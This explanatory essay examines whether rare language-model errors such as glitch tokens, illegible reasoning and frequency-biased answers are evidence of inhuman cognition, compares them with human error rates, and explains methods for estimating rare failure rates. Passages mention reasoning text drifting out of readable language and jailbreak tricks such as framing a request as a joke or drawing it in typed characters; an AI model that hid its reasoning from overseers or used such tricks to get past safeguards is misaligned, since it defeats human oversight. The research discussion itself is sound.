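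In early 2023 the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found many glitch tokens in OpenAI's models. The most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front, which is a Reddit username. When they asked a model to repeat it, the model answered "distribute". The name probably became a token because the user had posted very often in a forum where people count upwards together. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo published an automatic method for finding such tokens and found them in many other models.

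The model receives the whole name as one number and learns what that number stands for only from the texts in which it appears, so it can't copy a name it has never seen letter by letter, as a person could. When the name had no space in front, OpenAI's software split it into several familiar pieces, which a model should have been able to repeat easily.

Glitch tokens are good evidence that language models take in text differently from people, but much weaker evidence about how a model handles words that were common in its training data. A bizarre reply to "SolidGoldMagikarp" is no reason to think that the model misunderstands "goldfish", just as someone who can't read a smudged word might still understand the rest of the page.

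### Reasoning text that people can't read

Engineers train many recent models to write out their reasoning before they answer. In the simplest form of this training, a program rewards the model when its final answer is correct. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the reasoning, so the reasoning can drift away from ordinary language without lowering the reward.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way, the model's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that adding a reward for keeping to one language reduced the mixing but slightly lowered the model's performance. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that used words such as "vantage" and "disclaim" in senses that no dictionary gives.

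The researcher Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models later that year. Most of them, except Anthropic's Claude models, sometimes wrote illegible reasoning and then gave a readable answer. The problem was worse on harder questions. In one test, accuracy dropped by 53% when the model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it reach correct answers. But when Jose sampled the same questions repeatedly, more legible attempts were no more or less likely to be correct.

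If the illegible text helps produce the normal answer that follows, it is the most direct evidence that a model works differently from a person, but if it is only a leftover habit that training never penalized, it is much less informative. Jose's two results support different answers, so the question is open. Either way, the illegibility is weak evidence against the model's ability, since the answers that follow it are often right. It also doesn't fit the one-in-10,000 example well, because it can be common in the reasoning but very rare in the replies that users read.

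### Common answers and rare ones

The cognitive scientist Tom McCoy and his colleagues argued in 2023 that to understand a language model's failures, we should look at the task it was trained for. A model trained to predict text should do better when the task, the question and the answer are all common in text, even on tasks where frequency ought to make no difference, such as counting or decoding.

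"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was an improbable one. It also counted lists of 30 letters more accurately than lists of 29, and people write "30" much more often than "29".

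A pull towards common answers explains this last result better than tokenization, a common explanation of why models miscount letters, because a list of 29 letters should be no harder to split up than a list of 30. Suppose that a model's reading of the list favours 29 over 30 by 3 to 1, but that 30 is five times as common an answer as 29. If the model combines the two using Bayes' rule, the odds become 5 to 3 in favour of 30, and greedy decoding gives the wrong number every time. If the reading favoured 29 by 20 to 1, the same model would answer 29.

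The results also agree with those of LeBrun and colleagues. A model that underestimates the probability of rare but well-formed sentences will do badly whenever the correct answer is one of them.

McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did far better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate on common tasks and answers than on rare ones, and it needed less reasoning text to get the common ones right. Current models are much stronger than o1, so these results don't show how large the effect is today.

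The preference for common text is the cause that best supports the diagnostic argument, because it comes from the model itself rather than from a server fault or chance in sampling. It also helps the model on ordinary questions, where the common answer is usually right, so it may contribute to good replies too. However, the failures it produces are seldom gibberish. A model that counts 29 letters as 30 has made a mistake that a person might make, and a wrongly decoded message may be a fluent and sensible sentence. The evidence of something unhuman is in the pattern across many such answers, which a reader who looks only for gibberish will miss.

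### Finding the cause of a strange output

A user who gets gibberish usually can't tell what caused it, but an engineer with the right records often can. The engineer would find the first bad token and recompute its probability on machines known to work. If the probability was high on the original server but is tiny on the other machines, the server was at fault. If it is tiny everywhere, the token was an unlucky draw, unless such tokens come up much more often than their probabilities allow, in which case the code that picks tokens is faulty. If it is high everywhere, the trained model itself favours the nonsense, and the output can count as evidence in the diagnostic argument.

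| Cause | Typical symptom | What it shows about how the model writes ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in serving | Word salad or stray scripts in bursts, often in one product or on some servers | Nothing, because the same model writes normally on other machines |
| Training loss that barely registers gibberish | Small probabilities for garbled text on all sorts of prompts | Very little, because networks of very different kinds could keep them |
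| Unlucky draw | A reply that starts well and goes wrong; regenerating it usually helps | Little from the slip itself, more from whether the model recovers |
| Repetition | The same phrase until the length limit | The model continues patterns that a human writer would break off |
| Undertrained token | The same string sets off bizarre replies again and again | The model takes in tokens instead of letters, but may handle familiar words well |
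| Rewards for the final answer alone | Odd words or mixed languages in the reasoning, then a readable answer | Possibly a great deal, if the odd text helps to reach the answer |
| Dependence on common tasks and answers | A fluent wrong answer to an unusual version of a familiar task | A great deal, because the same preference helps with ordinary questions |

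## How human errors compare with model errors

An output is inhuman only if people don't produce it. Tracing a bad output to its cause shows how a model came to write it, but the diagnostic argument uses a likelihood ratio, so it also needs to include how often a person would write the same thing. People make occasional errors too. They swap words, mistype, tick boxes without reading the question and now and then doze off mid-sentence.

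### How often people slip

Conversation is a good source of human errors because speakers have no time to edit. In *Slips of the tongue in the London-Lund corpus of spontaneous conversation*, Garnham, Shillcock and colleagues searched transcripts of English conversation for slips. The collection has 34 texts, each with 5,000 words from people who didn't know they were being recorded, plus a smaller amount from people who did. One researcher marked every possible slip in a text, and then three or four researchers met to discard any with another plausible explanation. They kept 191, or about one per 1,000 words. One speaker said "burst into hilarics", apparently a blend of "hilarity" and "hysterics". Another said "fruit pickers" and then corrected it to "fruit growers".

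The real rate of slips is probably higher, and Garnham and colleagues call their estimate conservative. They left out errors of intonation and any wording the transcribers were unsure of, and they didn't count false starts, hesitations or repetitions as slips.

People also make errors when they write and calculate. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, draws on a century of research into human error to explain why spreadsheets contain so many mistakes. He puts people's accuracy at 99.5% to 99.8% for mechanical actions such as typing, 95% to 98% for more complex thoughts such as composing a sentence, and 0% for whole documents. The last figure follows from the others, because someone who gets 97% of sentences right has a 0.2% chance of writing 200 of them without an error.

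The table below adds rough figures from the tables engineers use to predict human error. The figure for multiplication comes from a compilation of studies on Panko's website.

| Task | Errors per 10,000 attempts | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest possible task | 1 | Engineers' tables |
| Reading a five-letter word on a clear display | 3 | Engineers' tables |
| Saying one word in conversation | About 10 | Garnham and colleagues |
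| Routine simple task | 10 | Engineers' tables |
| Typing and other mechanical actions | 20 to 50 | Panko |
| Multiplying five-digit numbers | About 150 | Panko's website |
| Composing a sentence | 200 to 500 | Panko |
| Reading a five-letter word on a blurred display | 300 | Engineers' tables |
| Complicated task that isn't routine | 1,000 | Engineers' tables |

There is no single human error rate to compare with a model's, because human error rates depend heavily on conditions. A blurred display, for example, makes misreading a word a hundred times as likely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps separate tables of human-error data for combinations of adverse conditions, for the time a task takes and for recovery from errors.

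People make errors far more often than the one-in-10,000 model. At one slip per 1,000 words, someone who speaks 500 words has a 39% chance of at least one slip, while the model has a 0.01% chance of producing gibberish in a reply of any length. But a slip is usually much closer to making sense than gibberish is. When one word replaces another, both are typically the same part of speech, as in "this spring has a seat in it". Speakers even adjust the grammar around a misplaced word. Someone who meant "they must be too tight for you" said "you must be too tight for them", changing "they" to "them" to suit its new position. A listener can usually work out what the speaker meant, which nobody can do with Grok's word salad.

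So we should compare how often models and people produce gibberish, but the rate for people is hard to find. The conversations contain at least 170,000 words, the equivalent of 340 passages of 500 words. If people lapsed into gibberish once in 10,000 such passages, the collection would have only a 3% chance of containing an example. Even if it did contain one, the researchers might have missed it, because they ignored wording that the transcribers couldn't make out.

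Inattentive people make stranger errors than talkative people. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) paid people online to judge which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. As a check, 12 of the trials paired an ordinary sentence with the same words in random order. Of 121 people, 21 (17%) failed the check by choosing the ordinary sentence fewer than 11 times. Someone who clicked at random would pass only 0.3% of the time, but someone who slipped on 5% of the trials would fail 12% of the time, so some of the 21 may have been attentive for most of the test.

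This experiment with paid volunteers shows that an appreciable share of people will choose word salad over English at least twice in a dozen attempts, though one experiment can't give a general rate for careless survey answers. Golan and colleagues replaced the 21 people who failed with people who passed, as most experimenters would. That makes sense for a study of how people judge sentences, but it also removes much of the tail of the human distribution before anyone compares it with a model's.

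### What readers fail to notice

Many comparisons depend on human judges, who miss errors. In 2019 the writer Sarah Constantin read the sample texts OpenAI published with GPT-2. They all looked normal when she skimmed them, but when she concentrated, she found that unicorns had one horn in one sentence and four in the next, that a morning mist cleared just as day turned to dusk, and that scientists had taken a sample from John F. Kennedy's chest to reconstruct his brain. A few of her acquaintances found nothing odd even when they tried.

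Her own attention depended on the subject. A passage about Spanish history interested her, and she found it obviously absurd. One about video games, which she doesn't care about, seemed fine to her. A reader of her essay suggested that people repair muddled text without noticing, much as they skip over a doubled "the". Another reader had taken some of the absurd passages for the work of a sloppy human writer.

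These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how many errors the readers missed. If the effect is common, it matters for any comparison that relies on quick human ratings. Suppose 10% of a model's texts and 2% of people's texts contradict themselves, and judges notice half of the contradictions in each group. They will report 5% and 1%, which shrinks the gap from eight percentage points to four. Panko describes a similar "error blindness" that leads people to underestimate how often they make mistakes in their own work and how hard those mistakes are to find.

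Constantin's observation applies to text that makes sense phrase by phrase but not as a whole. A skimming reader would still notice a page of unrelated words. Human judges are therefore likely to miss a model's subtler incoherence much more often than its gibberish.

Some human writing is incoherent in the same way. After eighteen years of grading essays, the economist Robin Hanson thought that the median student mostly learns which words go together. He said that when an exam question has one answer that sounds right and another that follows from the deeper ideas, most students give the wrong one. If he is right, some of what looks inhuman in a model's essay would also appear in undergraduate essays, and a fair judge would have to read both with the same care.

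### Whether model errors fall in different places

Human and model errors also differ in when they happen and what accompanies them. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, think these differences matter more than how frequent or severe the errors are. They say human mistakes tend to come at the edges of a person's knowledge and in clusters, so one calculus mistake suggests there will be others. People also make more mistakes when tired or distracted. Human mistakes often come with signs of doubt, because someone who is bad at calculus will also answer "I don't know" to questions about it. Schneier and Sanders say language models err at seemingly random times and on any topic, so a model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong. Models also make these errors with full confidence.

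Clustering makes errors easier to catch. Suppose a person and a model each answer 100 questions, 20 of them on calculus, and each gets ten wrong. All ten of the person's errors are in calculus, while the model's are spread evenly across all the questions. An editor who has time to check only the calculus answers will find all ten of the person's errors but only about two of the model's. Many institutions rely on this regularity in human errors. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count the surgical instruments after an operation because leaving one inside the patient is a known human error.

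Schneier and Sanders, writing in January 2025, give examples rather than measurements, so their claim is a hypothesis about the models of that time. Their point about confidence has some support from the news-source ratings that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite.

Their claim that errors are scattered at random fits the evidence less well. GPT-4 made more errors on ciphers with improbable answers, and Jones and colleagues often found much of the risk in a few prompts. *General Scales* predicted models' results from the demands of each question, which would have been impossible if errors fell evenly on all questions. Model errors may cluster around rare answers, odd strings and irrelevant remarks rather than school subjects, which would make them seem random to someone looking for a weak subject.

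Schneier and Sanders also list similarities. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as pollsters find it can change a person's. Models tend to guess familiar place names, perhaps in the same way that people say the first thing that comes to mind. Some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, also work on people. Others would not work on a person, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed characters. Schneier and Sanders accept that people sometimes make incomprehensible mistakes too, but say that these are rare and often a sign of a more serious problem.

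### Error consistency

To find out whether two systems fail in the same places, a tester can give both the same questions and compare their errors one by one. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, do this with a measure called error consistency, or κ (the Greek letter kappa). Two systems agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

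where the expected agreement is what two systems with those accuracies would reach if their errors were independent.

Suppose two systems each get 90 of 100 questions right. By chance, both would be right on 81 questions and both wrong on one, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they agree on 82, κ is 0, and knowing which questions one system gets wrong doesn't help predict the other's errors. If they agree on 94, κ is 12/18, or 0.67, and they share seven of their ten errors. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, so it doesn't measure whether the systems tend to fail on the same questions.

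Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and image classifiers. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. In one set of pictures, the shape came from one object and the surface texture from another. On these, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. ResNet-50 agreed much more with another network, CORnet-S (κ = 0.711), although CORnet-S was modelled on the brain. Networks with higher accuracy were more consistent with people on silhouettes, but not on the other three sets of pictures. These networks are old and don't process language, so the numbers are of historical interest. They show that systems can reach similar scores in very different ways, and that a model's agreement with people should be compared with the agreement between two people, which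 is well below 1.

Geirhos and colleagues say that an error consistency (κ) of zero means that two systems are not using the same strategy. But a language model that samples its answers could have a 10% chance of getting each question wrong, independently on each run. κ between two runs of the same model would then be about zero. A tester should therefore measure how well a model agrees with itself before concluding anything from its disagreement with people.

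The measure, κ, is also hard to interpret when one system is much more accurate than the other. If one gets 90% right and the other 60%, κ can't exceed 0.29, even if the better system fails only where the worse one does. A model that is much more accurate than people will therefore have a low κ with them, even if its few mistakes are humanlike.

A more serious problem for judging likeness is that κ ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and a model replies with gibberish, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. A model that failed on exactly the same questions as a person would have a κ of 1, even if it answered all of those questions with gibberish.

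κ is also no use for very rare failures on an ordinary test. If a person and a model each get one of 10,000 questions wrong, κ is 1 if they miss the same question and practically 0 if they miss different ones, so the result depends on a single item. Testers need questions hard enough for both to fail fairly often.

### Sentences chosen to make models disagree

Golan and colleagues selected such hard cases by looking for pairs of sentences that two models rank differently by probability. At least one of the models must then differ from people, and people's judgements show which.

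The study compared nine models, ranging from a table of how often pairs of words occur together to GPT-2. Every sentence had eight words. The 100 people who passed the attention check were native English speakers. They were split into ten groups of ten, and each group saw a different set of sentences. Each person judged 144 sentence pairs designed to make two models disagree, nine random pairs and the 12 control pairs, and said how confident they were.

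The models did not differ significantly on the random pairs, which came from Reddit comments. Even the table of word pairs predicted people's choices quite well. Clear differences appeared when Golan and colleagues picked pairs of real sentences on which the models disagreed. GPT-2 and a model called RoBERTa came closest to people's choices on those pairs.

They got an even wider separation with new sentences written by a program. The program started from a real sentence and replaced one word at a time, looking for changes that made the sentence less probable under one model but kept it at least as probable as the original under another. "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which was improbable under GPT-2 but acceptable under ELECTRA, another of the nine models. On pairs of such sentences, the three weakest models predicted people's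 choices far worse than chance.

GPT-2 did best overall but still made bizarre errors. It rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" about 40 billion times as probable as "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence. For all nine models, when people compared a real sentence with an altered version that the model rated at least as probable, they systematically chose the real one.

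Golan and colleagues conclude that a model can do well on typical sentences by relying on features that correlate with the ones that matter to people, so that only an unusual test will expose it. This is good support for the diagnostic argument, because searching for disagreements revealed a flaw in the table of word pairs that collecting more random sentence pairs would not have.

By its own probabilities, GPT-2 would produce the sentence about the antelope roughly once in 400 quadrillion attempts, so this error is not evidence that it often writes such sentences. Any particular eight-word sentence is very improbable, and a model can be badly wrong about which of two is more likely without a user ever seeing either. People also disagreed about many of the pairs of real sentences that divided the models, with at least nine of the ten people agreeing in only 37% of cases.

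All nine models date from about 2020 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models would perform. Golan and colleagues thought that stronger next-word predictors might close the gap, but also that a model might need other kinds of training, such as learning to represent the world and other people. Researchers could use the same method to choose between these possibilities, since it requires only two models and a way to compute the probability each assigns to a sentence.

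### Output that is too regular

A model's outputs can also be recognizably inhuman as a set, even when none of them is strange on its own. If a chatbot answered every greeting with the same friendly sentence, a judge who saw one reply would not object to it, but anyone who saw a hundred would know that no group of people talks like that.

The score that Hashimoto and colleagues devised can detect this because it doesn't rely on readers alone. They proved that the best possible judge needs only two numbers for each text, the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the model would. The second can be computed directly from the model. To estimate the first, they asked 20 people to rate how typical each sentence was, from 1 to 5, and averaged the ratings. On Reddit comments, where they could check the estimate, this average correlated closely with how often a sentence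 occurred (r = 0.92). A simple program then used the two numbers to guess whether a person or the model wrote each sentence.

As with the headlines, lowering the temperature made a model's replies to Reddit comments look more human to readers, but the full score fell from 0.56 to 0.49.

A good score doesn't rule out rare inhuman outputs, because Hashimoto and colleagues used only 100 sentences from people and 100 from the model in each evaluation. They say the score can be used to show that a model is poor, but not to certify that it is good.

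Training a model to be a helpful assistant seems to make some of its choices more regular. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama-3.1 after its initial training on text (the base model) with four versions trained further to follow instructions (the aligned models). They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, but all four aligned models favoured 7, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time.

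Neither a single answer of 7 nor a single short list of numbers is wrong or odd. When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the aligned versions most often gave lists with no repeats. Only about 0.15% of truly random lists have no repeats, and they typically have three. The base model's lists were close to random in this respect. In rock, paper, scissors against a program that knew the model's probabilities for its next move, the large base model lost 49% of rounds, while Meta's aligned version lost 67% because its moves were easier to predict.

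This regularity may be human-like. West and Potts point out that people also favour 7 and avoid repeats when they try to be random, and that people, like the aligned models, become more confident after doing well in a game. The base model may be less human-like here because it is better at being random. Settling this would require comparing how strongly people and models favour 7, but the experiment included no people.

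Even with human data, it is unclear which people to compare the model with. The model answered the question 1,500 times with no memory of its earlier answers. If 1,500 people answered once each, their preferences would vary, and 7 would only be the most common answer. One person answering 1,500 times would remember having said 7 and pick something else. The closest human equivalent would be one person who forgot each answer immediately, and that person might say 7 nearly every time. An aligned model could therefore be much more regular than a population without being more regular than an individual person in it.

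### Conditions for a fair comparison

People and models should get the same instructions, because the wording can affect the result. Hu and colleagues gave both the same instructions when they repeated the grammar test of Dentella and colleagues. Answers must also be scored the same way. A tester who accepts a hurried "C" from a person should accept a "C" from a model too, and record separately whether the text around it is inhuman.

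People learn from earlier questions, as the native speakers in that grammar test did when sentences were repeated. A model can't do this if it gets each question in a new conversation. To make the comparison fairer, a tester can either keep all the questions in one conversation, or give people and models the same worked examples beforehand and compare only their first attempts.

Time limits are harder to match. Showing someone a picture for a fifth of a second has no natural equivalent for a language model, though limiting how much reasoning it may write before answering is a rough one. Long sessions are also a problem because people make more mistakes as they tire. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the questions separately for each person. Otherwise everyone would do badly on the same late questions, and their errors would look consistent only because of fatigue.

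Testers should also apply the same rule to people and models when they discard data. Golan and colleagues excluded people who chose scrambled sentences, and West and Potts excluded model outputs that didn't follow the instructions, which were a small fraction for every model. Both exclusions were reasonable for the studies' purposes, but comparing the people from one study with the models from another could make either side look more reliable than it is. The discarded cases matter most when comparing rare errors, so testers need to keep them and report how many there were.

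Finally, a fair comparison gives the human and the model the same chance to correct their errors. The speaker who said "fruit pickers" corrected it within seconds, and a writer would have deleted it before anyone saw it. Comparing a model's first draft with an edited newspaper article counts the editor's work as part of the journalist's ability, while comparing a chatbot's revised answer with live speech favours the model.

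How much help a tester should allow a model depends on the claim being tested. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combining the answers, and note that people wouldn't put up with this. To test whether a model is human-like, the tester should leave out such aids, because they would hide the behaviour being tested. To test whether it is human-level at some job, the tester can allow them, as long as the person it is compared with can also use a spellchecker, take a break and ask a colleague to read the result.

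## Measuring how often a known failure occurs

To compare a model fairly with people, testers need to know how often it fails. If they already know what kind of failure to look for, such as endless loops, the obvious method is to collect many outputs and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but the number of outputs needed soon becomes impractical for rare ones.

### Counting failures

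Suppose a tester collects n independent outputs and none is a failure. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − ε)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for ε gives about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. To claim with the same confidence that a model fails at most once in 100,000 outputs, the tester needs about 300,000 outputs without a failure.

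Smaller tests reveal very little. The model that fails on one in 10,000 outputs will produce 500 outputs without a failure 95% of the time, and that result only rules out failure rates above 0.6%, which is 60 times the true rate.

Measuring a rate takes more outputs than putting a limit on it. The typical error, as a share of the true rate, is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. Reducing the error to about 10% therefore takes 100 failures, however many outputs are needed to find them.

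| Failure rate | Clean outputs needed to show that the rate is no higher | Outputs needed to measure it to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

These figures assume that every output comes from a newly drawn prompt. If a tester instead draws 300 prompts, generates 1,000 outputs from each and sees no failures, the 300,000 outputs put a tight limit on the average failure rate for those prompts. But the test used only 300 independent draws from the prompts that people might type, so up to 1% of all such prompts could still fail every time.

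### Asking the same question 100 times

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, compared safety tests that draw a few outputs per prompt, as is usual, with tests that draw many more. The study used about 225 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five per risk category. Four models, including GPT-4o and a small Gemma model from Google, answered each prompt three times at temperature zero (greedy decoding), then 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Failures included harmful answers, missing refusals and incoherent text.

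With three samples, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures. With more samples, some prompts that had looked safe occasionally produced failures, and models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. In a preliminary test of the Gemma model alone, with 100 samples per prompt at each temperature, about 5.5% of outputs were failures at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

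A model whose most probable answer is harmful will give that answer every time at temperature zero, so failures at that setting are not surprising in themselves. More surprisingly, some prompts got a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another with the same settings, even though greedy decoding should produce the same text each time. Broadwater doesn't trace the cause, but a common one is rounding errors in the model's arithmetic. These can depend on which other requests the server is processing, and a tiny difference can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher.

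Broadwater concludes that tests with one to three samples per prompt underestimate risk. That is true if risk means the number of prompts that can fail. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of producing no failures in three samples, but less than a 1% chance in 100. Such tests don't underestimate the average failure rate, because each sample of that prompt has a 5% chance of failing however many the tester takes. A tester who wants only the average and has a fixed number of outputs to sample should use them on new prompts. Repeats are useful for finding out whether users can escape a failure by regenerating the reply.

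Broadwater's estimates mostly settled after 20 to 50 samples, but only because these failures were common. A hundred samples without a failure put an upper limit of 3% on a prompt's failure rate, which is 300 times the rate of the model that fails once in 10,000.

### Sampling where failures are common

To measure a rarer failure, a tester can sample from a different distribution, one in which the failure is common, and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives the reply y to some prompt, and q(y) the probability of the same reply under the other distribution, which usually comes from an altered copy of the model that fails often. The failure rate is the sum of p(y) over all failing replies. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

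failure rate = Σ 1[y fails] × p(y) = Σ q(y) × 1[y fails] × p(y)/q(y),

where 1[y fails] is 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The last expression is an average over replies drawn from q. The tester therefore draws n replies from q, gives each failing reply a weight of p(y)/q(y) and every other reply a weight of zero, and takes the average. The weights are easy to calculate for anyone with access to both models' token probabilities.

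Suppose that gibberish has a total probability of 1 in 10,000 under the model, and that q makes every gibberish reply 5,000 times as probable, which raises the total to one half. Of 500 replies drawn from q, about 250 will be gibberish. Each has a weight of 1/5,000, so the weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. The typical error is about 4.5% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about five million replies to be as accurate.

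The estimate is unbiased as long as q gives some probability to every failing reply the model can produce. Unbiased means that the estimate would equal the true rate on average over many repetitions of the test. If q gave a failing reply zero probability, the tester could never draw it, and every estimate would omit its share of the failure rate.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the model fails in two ways, endless loops and word salad, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The altered copy loops half the time but produces word salad only once in a million replies. Almost every run of 500 replies will then contain about 250 loops and no word salad. Each loop has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate comes out at about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. Repeating the test gives nearly the same answer, so it doesn't reveal the error.

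About one run in 2,000 contains a reply of word salad. That single reply has a weight of 50 and raises the run's estimated failure rate to 10%. The method is right on average only because of these rare, extreme overestimates. A tester who does one run will almost certainly not get one, and will report half the true rate with great confidence.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that shows where the trouble comes from. If r is the probability of a failure under q, then

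variance of the estimate = (ε²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how unevenly q has raised the probabilities of different failures. The (1 − r)/r part shrinks as failures become more common under q, and χ² is zero only if q raises all of them by the same factor. In the example with loops and word salad, (1 − r)/r is about 1 and χ²/r is about 250,000.

The tester can't see the second number, however, because the replies that would reveal it are the ones missing from the sample. A common check is the effective sample size. For m failing replies with weights w, the ratio

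(Σw)² / (m × Σw²)

is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to 0 if one of them dwarfs the rest. In a run that contains only loops, the weights are all equal and the ratio is a perfect 1, although the test has missed half of the failures. Yang and colleagues warn that this ratio can't certify that q covers the failures nobody has observed.

Long replies make the weights harder to control, because the differences between the two models multiply from token to token. If the original model gives every token of a 500-token reply a probability 5% higher than the altered copy does, the weight of that reply is about 40 billion. Gibberish is an especially hard target because there are far more ways to write nonsense than to answer one particular question, and an altered copy that produces one style of nonsense may hardly ever produce the others.

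Mixing in some replies from the original model helps a little. If a tenth of the replies come from the original, no weight can exceed 10, which rules out the largest overestimates. But this rarely finds the missing failures. In a run of 500 replies, 50 would come from the original model, and the chance that at least one of them is word salad is only 0.25%.

### Rates from 1 in 10,000 down to one in a billion

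Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often five small models would give a harmful answer to each of 313 requests. For each request, they drew 1,000 answers from an altered copy of the model and compared the weighted average with a plain count over 10,000 answers from the original. The two estimates generally agreed. Across their experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, and they report that 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made things up in reply to harmless but leading questions. The advantage was again larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

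Plain counts are a poor check at the lowest rates. A request with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 gets an average of one harmful answer in 10,000, but gets none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests with a count of zero, so the remaining requests with that true rate would have an average count of about 1.6, which overstates the rate by almost 60%. The agreement is therefore better evidence for rates of 1 in 1,000 and above than for the lower rates at which the method would be most useful.

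Their estimates can also change greatly with a request's wording. They had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without any attempt to trick the model. For one request, the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1.4 in ten million with the original wording and 1.4 in 1,000 with the worst rewrite, a factor of 10,000. A test with 10,000 plain samples is too small to confirm the lower figure, but even if that figure is wrong by a factor of 100, we could infer almost nothing about the rate for one wording from the rate for another.

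Yang and colleagues wanted reliable reference values for much rarer events, so they chose events whose probability they could calculate another way. In their main test, the event is that a particular token appears in a reply of up to 50 tokens. For any reply, they could add up the probabilities the model gave that token at each step until it first appeared. The average of this sum over many replies is the probability that the token appears. Even replies without the token contribute to the average, so the reference values are precise down to about one in a billion.

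Their estimator is the same weighted average. They revise the altered copy in rounds, using the effective sample size after each round to decide how strongly to bias it towards the event. They tested this on more than 300 events with GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. For tokens with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the estimator was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to prepare the altered copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, roughly one estimate in 20 was wrong by a factor of about 16 or more. That is a large error for most purposes, but researchers could still distinguish a rate of one in ten million from one in 10,000.

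The appearance of a named token is a much simpler event than gibberish, because a program can recognise it with certainty and it is obvious in which direction to alter the model. Yang and colleagues chose such events as stand-ins because nobody could check the estimates for more realistic failures. It is not yet known whether the method works as well when the failure has no single recognisable form. Both methods also need access to the model's internals, which rules out most outside tests of commercial chatbots. For failures such as harmful answers, they depend on an automatic judge, and its mistakes directly affect the estimate.

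### Near-perfect scores in arithmetic

The same correction works if the tester alters the distribution of questions instead of the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that leading models answer almost perfectly. "Five nines" is engineers' shorthand for success 99.999% of the time. Kim and colleagues turned nine of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, which gave roughly 100,000 versions of each. In one, a person sees a fish of a certain length with remoras attached, and the model must work out the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the fish's.

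They tested three inexpensive models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b with little reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each question several times, and the question counted as a failure if the most common answer was wrong or there was a tie.

The failures were concentrated on particular values. In a problem about the ratio of sugar to water in coffee, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the number for water was 1. In the example Kim and colleagues print, the model added an irrelevant conversion from cups to teaspoons. In a juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue, and in one case it gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Errors that cluster around a number aren't obviously inhuman, since many people tend to get a particular product wrong, such as 7 × 8.

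Kim and colleagues used this clustering to reduce the number of questions they needed. They began by choosing all values equally often, noted which ones appeared in failures, and made those more likely in the next round. After ten rounds they were sampling mostly values prone to failure, and they used the weights p/q to correct for the changed frequencies. For Gemini on the template where 35 × 43 caused failures, uniform sampling would have needed 156 times as many questions for an equally precise estimate. For every other pairing of model and template, the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and for some there was hardly any.

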